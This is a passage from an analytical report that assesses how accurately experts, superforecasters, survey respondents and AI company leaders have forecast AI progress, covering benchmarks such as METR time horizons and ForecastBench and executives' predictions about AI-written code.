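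The institute's post doesn't give the superforecasters' median for 2026, so this question can't show which group was closer. Individual panelists also differed a great deal. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across the first three waves to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A sizeable minority of experts could therefore be accurate even if the median is not, and the institute hopes to identify them.

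Figures for both groups are available for the second benchmark. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the system can complete at a given success rate. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

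In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

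That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two. For the experts' median to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months, and for the superforecasters' median, by only 13%. Unless progress nearly stopped or METR revises its estimate downwards, both medians were too low. The superforecasters' median is only six minutes higher than the experts', so the outcome will provide almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

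Both groups expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 in eight months, which implies doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. A second question in the wave asked when the record would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, roughly in line with their short-term forecast, while the median expert said 2030. The experts apparently expected progress to slow after 2026, although the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

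### Whether superforecasters still expect slower progress

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than experts did, and that made their forecasts less accurate. The panel's early waves showed a milder version of the same tendency. More recent waves are mixed:

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, end of 2030 (asked in 2025) | 20% | 8% |
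| Large data centres' capacity worldwide, end of 2030 (late 2025) | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| AI beats superforecasters' baseline on ForecastBench (early 2026) | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| First 80% time horizon of eight hours (spring 2026) | 2030 | 2028 |

The change is probably not due only to which questions the institute asked. It asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale of important technologies. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half.

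Superforecasters may have responded more to recent progress because they started out more sceptical or because they are more willing to update. They may also have moved towards the experts' forecasts after reading them. Four months of discussion about long-run risks in the tournament did little to move superforecasters towards the experts, but by 2026 the panelists had also seen several more years of AI progress. If the two groups' forecasts continue to converge, comparing their accuracy will become less useful because their scores will converge too.

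One of the panel's questions was about ForecastBench, the institute's test of how accurately AI systems forecast, which compares them with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The institute described superforecasters as the group most bullish about AI forecasting because they gave the earliest date for AI beating the benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of those who gave early dates also argued that beating it wouldn't mean much. They pointed out that the human forecasts came from a single round, and that many questions were about weather, sports or financial data, which suit AI systems. One respondent added that the institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass by chance.

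A panelist could therefore give an early date because of a low opinion of the test, without being very optimistic about AI. That doesn't make the forecast bad, because the panelists were asked when AI systems would pass this particular test, and its weaknesses affect the answer. The question is also unusual because the superforecasters were the insiders. Some of them may have known the benchmark well, and all of them knew the work that AI systems had to match.

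The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. A p-value that high means the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that the two are equally accurate or that the system is better. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

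Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, and that the statistical adjustment connecting the two becomes less reliable each month. The institute accepts that the adjustment is becoming less reliable and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The problem is real, although Good Judgment has a commercial reason to dispute the claim because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

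*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also found only a small gap, using current human forecasts. It compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. They are not the superforecasters on the panel, so this result can't settle the panel's question, but it makes a date well before 2030 more plausible. If an AI system clearly beats the ForecastBench baseline by the end of 2027, both medians will have been too late, with the superforecasters' closer by two years.

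Superforecasters also gave the higher probability on one question about harm. In the ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. A forecaster can expect more accidents without expecting faster progress, so this difference is weak evidence about which group is more optimistic about the technology.

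### The question about a future vote

The panel's first wave included a question that both its respondents and its authors found confusing. It described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments by itself. Respondents had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

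The question asked for a share of votes, and the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would look most like the rapid scenario, but titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed that the share of votes and the probability can be quite different.

Suppose a panelist thinks that 85% of the panel will vote "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will do so even if it isn't. If the panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected vote is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. The institute scores this question by squared error, so 35% is the panelist's best answer. If a panelist with the same view of the panel answered 23% instead, that would imply they give rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

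We can't convert the published 23% in this way, because nobody knows how many panelists understood the question. At least one superforecaster said he had answered it as if it asked for the probability of rapid progress. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and nothing at the end reminded panelists what to estimate. The 23% is probably a mixture of predicted votes and stated probabilities.

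The institute corrected the wording of its results after the criticism. It defended asking about the vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but they can count votes and so score the question. It also said, and titotal agreed, that the report's main findings rest on much more than this question, which was one of 18. titotal suggested asking panelists for the probability directly and then asking separately about the vote, so that readers would know what panelists believe and the institute would still have a question it could score.

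Another problem, raised by a commenter on titotal's post, is that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, if slowly and with occasional help. Respondents who expect less than that can only choose the slow scenario. The range of options may also give respondents the impression that a good deal of progress is certain. In that case, their answers would make the panel look more confident of progress than its members are.

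The eighth wave used a similar vote for artificial general intelligence. The question will resolve as yes if more than half of the panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A panelist who thinks such a system will arrive in 2035, but that colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2040. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. These dates therefore depend on when forecasters expect the panel to recognize the technology, as well as when they expect it to arrive.

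### Biosecurity and a pilot with METR

The Forecasting Research Institute has also compared experts and superforecasters in two smaller studies. For a 2025 study of biological risks from language models, it surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. It asked, among other things, when AI systems would acquire certain abilities that could help someone cause a biological disaster. Both groups predicted 2030 or later. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that AI systems already had some of these abilities.

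Part of the mistake was about what AI could already do. An AI company researcher who had tested the latest model on biology problems might have known the answer without forecasting, while even an excellent forecaster would have missed it without looking at recent test results. The experts were presumably specialists in biological risk who didn't have that kind of access to the latest model. Both groups again underestimated AI, but the study doesn't show how well the people who build these systems would have done.

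In the other study, a pilot survey, METR and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether automating AI research would make AI progress much faster. METR (2025) invited people as experts if they had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI. All eight experts had some practice in forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. METR says the eight aren't representative of AI experts in general.

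The main question was about effective compute, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

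Participants then answered again, assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concludes that seeing AI systems do such research would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. On this reading, the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would soon be able to do the research, and largely agreed with the experts about how much acceleration would follow if it could.

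The experts' numbers are harder to interpret. If someone's probability stays the same after learning that AI can do month-long research, they must have been nearly certain of it already or think it makes no difference. Neither seems likely for a typical expert. But with eight participants, the median depends on the middle two, who may not be the same people for both questions. Participants also seem to have understood effective compute in different ways.

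The two groups still disagreed widely about how rapid progress would affect society. METR asked about four extreme events, including COVID-scale disasters and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained.

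The forecasts can't be scored yet. The main question stays open until 2029, unless the acceleration comes sooner. Someone will also have to judge how much effective compute has grown, because METR defined it through the opinion of a hypothetical expert panel. The forecasts that assume AI can do month-long research can be scored only if AI reaches that level in time. If it doesn't, nobody will learn whether the experts' 20.5% or the superforecasters' 18% was the better estimate.

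## Open surveys of AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its panel and asks experts and superforecasters the same questions. Other surveys are open to any volunteer or sent to everyone who has published at certain conferences. These surveys can show how well people with some technical knowledge forecast AI, but not whether superforecasters would have done better, because none has a matched sample of superforecasters.

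### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers had promoted the survey on Twitter, in their newsletter and through their own networks. According to Epoch AI's later analysis of the results, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. About 15% of all respondents, or some 60 people, had more than five years of experience.

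The background questions covered years of experience and views about advanced AI, but apparently not employers. Some respondents may well work at frontier developers, but nobody can separate their forecasts from those of students or interested readers. The forecasts below therefore come from a self-selected group of mostly junior AI experts.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
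|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
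| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the code that an AI system starts from scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1 by outperforming that solution.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the values in the table would have been wrong by 40. On most benchmarks, respondents also avoided the large underestimates of the 2022 tournament. The main exception was Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that many people expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on it because doing so would invite scrutiny. Others cited the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extend the existing trend.

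Some of the error came from starting values that were too low. Binksmith and colleagues learned afterwards that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% on Cybench for OpenAI's o1 model, not 35%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from the correct starting value and halved the error. The revenue figure was also out of date, because it used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December, the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. More than half of the error would have remained, because revenue grew by a factor of almost five.

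Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because some respondents extrapolated from a reported score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open. The organisers later excluded that score because it took the best of five attempts at each problem. The best score they accepted for the end of 2024 was 62%.

The outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if tested, in which case the median forecast was too low. OSWorld's operators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after respondents had made their forecasts but before the question settled.

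### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

Respondents answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be without safeguards. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so respondents had to predict the company's conduct as well as its technology. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, a model's ability to act without human control. Both ratings had risen to medium by April 2025.

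OpenAI replaced its rating system that month, which made the other two questions hard to resolve. The new system left out persuasion, so that question, which had a median forecast of 40%, was never resolved. It also redefined the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, whose rating respondents had given a 30% chance of rising from medium to high. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would have to leave this question unresolved, but Epoch AI later resolved it as yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition.

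If the disputed question counts as a yes, the median forecasts on the three settled questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14. Three questions are too few to measure skill, and one disputed outcome can easily change the result on such a small set.

The forecasters' reasoning on the biological question was partly right. Many argued that AI systems would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI knows of no case in which they have. But a model could also qualify as high-risk by substantially helping people with only basic training, and the forecasters underestimated that possibility. The experts and top forecasters in the 2025 biosecurity study made much the same mistake.

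### Accurate medians and individual calibration

The median forecast for FrontierMath was less than one point from the outcome, partly because of lucky timing. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI announced during the survey that o3 had scored about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The median of the two groups combined was 40%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the median would have been around 10%, another large underestimate. An OpenAI researcher who already knew o3's results could have avoided that error.

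Knowing the benchmark well was less useful. Epoch AI created FrontierMath on commission from OpenAI, yet the person who wrote its review had predicted in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and he expected AI systems to solve most of them. In hindsight, he thought these levels didn't match how difficult the problems are for AI systems, partly because the systems can guess some answers without a full argument. He had also read too much into o3's sudden jump.

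An accurate median doesn't show that individual forecasters are calibrated, even when timing plays no part. Suppose half of a group is certain that a score will be 20% and the other half is certain that it will be 60%. The median, conventionally the average of the two middle forecasts, is 40%. If the score turns out to be 40%, the median is exactly right even though every forecaster was certain of a wrong answer.

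The survey also let people add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and these are a better test. About 77% of the 906 valid intervals across the seven questions in the table contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The share was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public opinion together. By question, it ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified.

This is a surprisingly good result for a mostly junior group, but it comes from the minority who gave intervals. On RE-Bench, 149 of the 380 people who answered gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more practised forecasters. The 906 intervals were also scored against only seven outcomes, all from the same year of AI progress. Even if those outcomes were independent, average coverage would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

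Average coverage can also hide opposite errors, since one person's ranges may be much too wide and another's much too narrow. Seven questions are too few to identify who makes which error, because even among perfectly calibrated people, about 15% would have the outcome fall within four or fewer of their seven intervals.

### Who did well

Several of the highest-ranked participants who let the organisers publish their names study AI forecasting for a living. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st and had reviewed the Good Judgment Project's evidence in 2019, ranked eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3 was announced.

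All three AI Futures forecasters were in the top tenth. They did especially well on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than most respondents, and on public opinion, where they expected a smaller change. They did worst on some benchmarks, where they predicted too much progress. AI Futures helped run the survey, a possible conflict of interest, but its researcher Eli Lifland, who settled the questions and chose the scoring method, left himself off the leaderboard. The three are also colleagues who probably share many views, so their results are not independent of one another. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that people who know about AI and have practice forecasting it can do better than most people who only know about AI.

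Cotra ranked high despite making large errors, which she reviewed on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was only a little better than the median, but because almost everyone's forecast was far too low, the error did little to lower her rank.

Her forecasts for 2026 soon erred in the opposite direction. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tests would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In a mid-year post, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative. Correcting the new forecast for her 2025 benchmark errors would have lowered it and made it less accurate.

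The organisers wanted to know whether AI experts did better than other respondents, but the published scores don't appear to include that comparison. The scores are broken down by when respondents expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than humans. Those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

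That result weakens an inference that AI Futures Project draws from the survey. The median respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030 and was about right on the benchmarks, which naively suggests that progress is on course for 2030. But respondents who expected it later predicted the benchmarks just as accurately. People can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what those scores will lead to, so one year of scores isn't enough to determine who is right about 2030.

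The survey didn't report results by forecasting record either. Its questions also appeared on Metaculus, which could have provided a comparison group of practised forecasters, but Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had attracted only three to five forecasters per question by early 2025. Hundreds of people with AI experience had answered the main survey, so adding even 30 superforecasters would have made it much more useful for comparing the groups.

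### Carlini's ranges

A survey by a researcher at a frontier developer gives a less favourable impression of people's confidence. In November 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked readers roughly 30 questions about the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Nicholas Carlini, who works on the security of AI systems, was then at Google DeepMind, and in March 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic (*Career Update*, 2025). Anyone could answer the survey on his personal website, so respondents did not necessarily work at AI companies, and answers were anonymous unless people chose otherwise.

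Respondents estimated the probability of an event for half of the questions, and for the other half they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One of the range questions was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming competition. A respondent with no idea could have answered 0% to 100%.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) plotted people's ranges for this question and found them so narrow and scattered that no possible outcome would fall inside more than half of them. About 90% of the ranges should have contained the answer, so the overconfidence was clear before the outcome was known. He found similar overconfidence on all the questions. As a rough guide, if errors follow a normal distribution, ranges that contain the answer half the time need to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

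The problem was that confident respondents disagreed, some expecting rapid progress and others very little, so moving everyone's forecasts up or down would not fix it. The method can't identify which respondents were overconfident. Some may have been well calibrated, but because the answers are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether these included company researchers.

These ranges are hard to reconcile with the AI Digest survey, in which about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Carlini asked about outcomes two to five years ahead instead of one, and people may not widen their ranges enough for the longer period. AI Digest also made intervals optional, which probably filtered out many people who don't think in ranges. If so, AI Digest's results may better reflect how technical readers forecast when they volunteer a range, and Carlini's may be a better guide to how they forecast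 when asked for one.

Carlini wrote in February 2025 that it was too early to grade the answers, although he noted that o3 probably already beat more than 90% of contestants at competitive programming. He promised to remind respondents of their forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030. No full scoring seems to have appeared yet. The questions about 2027 will be the relevant ones for this report, because those about 2030 look too far ahead to count as near-term.

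### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has invited researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences to take its surveys. Some respondents work at AI companies. The first survey asked, among other things, when AI would be able to do various narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers about six and a half years later.

The experts' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 50% for every task would have scored 0.25, and choosing at random between 10%, 50% and 90% would have scored about 0.36 on average. By Levermore's count, the experts had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. He also tested whether the forecasts were too early or too late by moving all the predicted developments later or sooner by a factor of 1.5. The score worsened to 0.26 when he moved them later and to 0.29 when he moved them sooner,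 so the original forecasts were not much too early or too late.

This is a respectable record, but the experts' lead over someone who says 50% every time is small and depends on some debatable judgements. In the forum version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, he explains that he wrote it quickly and had to decide himself whether some milestones had happened. He changed his mind about two of them, one involving the computer game StarCraft, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21 and removed a third of the experts' lead. He also counted only milestones that AI systems had reached publicly. If companies had privately reached others, actual progress was slightly faster relative to the experts' forecasts than his count suggests.

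The later surveys contain at least one clear underestimate of AI progress. In autumn 2023, the conference authors predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python programs around 2025, although AI systems could probably already do so. As in the biosecurity study, many respondents seem to have misjudged what AI could already do as well as how it would progress.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, have also moved earlier. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports that the median year for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, which dates from December 2024 and was published in September 2026. At around the same time as the latest survey, AI Digest's respondents gave 2030, although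 their question covered only cognitive tasks.

A shift of 17 years in about two years suggests that the researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected slower progress than they then saw. The shift doesn't measure their accuracy, because the event hasn't happened and the surveys didn't follow a fixed group of people. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, the median date by which machines could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Because such similar questions produced such different dates, neither date is a good basis for judging how well these researchers understand the next three years.

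AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed those from people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Unless AI Impacts changes how it finds participants, its future surveys may include even fewer of these researchers.

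## Predictions made by AI company staff

Surveys reach few researchers at frontier developers, but people at these companies often make predictions in interviews, livestreams and social media posts. The table lists eight predictions that included dates.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | None | About half of Anthropic's merged code after seven months, by an outside estimate |
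| Amodei, same occasion | AI may write essentially all code within twelve months | None | Over 80% at Anthropic after fourteen months, by its own figure |
| Amodei, same occasion | AI can do any remote work within two to four years | "Maybe 70 or 80 percent" | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | "Plausible" | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
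| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | An AI that works as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | "Probably" | No agreed test |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most code for Meta's Llama research within 12 to 18 months | None | Open until late October 2026 |
| Alexander Wei, doctoral student, 2021 | 30% on MATH by July 2025 | None | Above 97% |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A dated scenario of very fast progress | None for the scenario | About 65% of the predicted pace by the authors' first grading |

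Six of the eight come from chief executives. Of the three, only Amodei has worked as an AI researcher.

### The share of code written by AI

In a public conversation on 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted how soon AI would write most code (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He expected programmers to keep specifying what they wanted and making the main design decisions, so he wasn't predicting that their jobs would disappear within a year.

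He also didn't say whose code he meant. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction as applied to the whole industry. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the prediction would be right only if the true share were far higher than these estimates.

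*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses a reading more favourable to Amodei and considers only Anthropic's own code. The post appeared a little over seven months after the prediction. It estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into code bases that staff share or the company deploys. A minority of teams were at around 90%. The share for the whole company would be closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code were counted, including scripts run once and thrown away. These estimates rely partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

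Amodei gave varying accounts of how much of Anthropic's code AI wrote. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". In a later interview he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. An Anthropic employee told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Redwood Research considers false. People at the company were apparently unsure of the share at the time, which must have made it harder to forecast.

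By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). Cherny is only one engineer, and an unusually keen user of AI. The best company-wide figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share was below 90%, Anthropic still hadn't reached Amodei's first figure fourteen months after he said it would take at most six.

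However, a forecast of little change would have been no more accurate. If we take half of merged code as the outcome, Amodei's 90% was 40 percentage points too high, while a forecast that the share would stay in the low single digits would have been about 47 points too low. Amodei correctly predicted a very large change but expected it too soon.

The Brier penalty for Amodei's failed prediction depends on how sure he was. Redwood Research treats "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which would give roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and a penalty of 0.42. If Amodei meant only that success was as likely as not, the penalty is 0.25, and if he was 90% sure, it is 0.81. Redwood's author had expected the prediction to fail and thinks his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning that it gave the outcome slightly more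 than twice the probability. But the author didn't publish a full forecast in advance either, so the comparison uses probabilities reconstructed afterward for both forecasts.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman presented the research intern partly as a goal and partly as a forecast. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI aimed to have one by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. He warned, "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). He also said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have the intern by then (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). "Plausible" could mean 30% or 70%. If OpenAI did succeed, a 30% forecast would receive a Brier penalty of 0.49 and a 70% forecast a penalty of 0.09.

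On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its intern goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven (2026) had already given this task length in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, so OpenAI didn't choose it after seeing the results. But Heaven described an autonomous intern, whereas the September definition has people directing it.

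The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The goal was about longer tasks, of a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Human interns need help too, so these figures don't show that OpenAI missed its goal. But the company didn't say beforehand what success rate, or how much help, would count as a failure. People would probably accept OpenAI's verdict if they only require the system to complete some tasks of that length with guidance, but probably not if they expect to leave an intern alone for three days.

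OpenAI's other measurements are inconclusive. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments each, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal.

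The second half of Altman's announcement, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, has become harder to score. In a 2026 blog post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an "internal belief" that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interprets this as a retreat from full automation, for reasons that could be technical or social. The September post again used the earlier phrase, "an automated AI researcher". If OpenAI has a system in 2028 that does 40% of its research alongside people, it will have met the blog post's version of the prediction but arguably not the original.

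### Meta's expectations for AI engineers

In January 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Nolan 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). AI systems in 2025 could do some of what a mid-level engineer does, but the words "effectively" and "sort of" make it hard to say how much they had to do for the prediction to be correct.

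In late April, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, that he guessed AI would write most of the code for research on Llama, Meta's family of language models at the time, within 12 to 18 months. He meant agents that take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team", and he didn't count autocomplete.

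Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts since January. But his January prediction and the later one are about different things, and the later one sets a higher standard for quality. Engadget's and Patel's headlines also broadened the later prediction from the code for one research effort to most of Meta's code. A company-wide figure therefore wouldn't show whether the prediction came true, and Meta doesn't seem to have published a figure for Llama research.

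Meta has published a measure of productivity. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents, and that the heaviest users' output had risen 80% in a year. We can't infer from this what share of code AI writes. A Redwood Research author argues that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, so AI's share of code can rise steeply while output rises only a little. The author guesses that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

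On 2 July 2026 Zuckerberg told employees that over at least the previous four months, the development of AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Reuters, which heard a recording (Aaj News, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, 2026). He was referring to expectations from January and February 2026, not to his 2025 predictions. In those months Meta's executives were planning a reorganisation and were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

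This miss is unusually informative because Meta acted on the expectation. In May it laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI. Its executives presumably believed a forecast on which they based such a large reorganisation, whereas executives can exaggerate in an interview with few consequences. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, replied that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry and not Meta in particular, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. If so, Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence about forecasts of AI progress in general. But Wang had a reason to give this reading, since the alternative was that his own division had fallen behind.

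The disappointment may not extend to programming. Four weeks later, on its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta said coding was the first area in which agents had really taken off. Zuckerberg also predicted in July that Meta would begin to see larger benefits from its AI investments within three to six months. That period ends in early January 2027, but he didn't say how to measure the benefits.

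### A future OpenAI researcher and a former one

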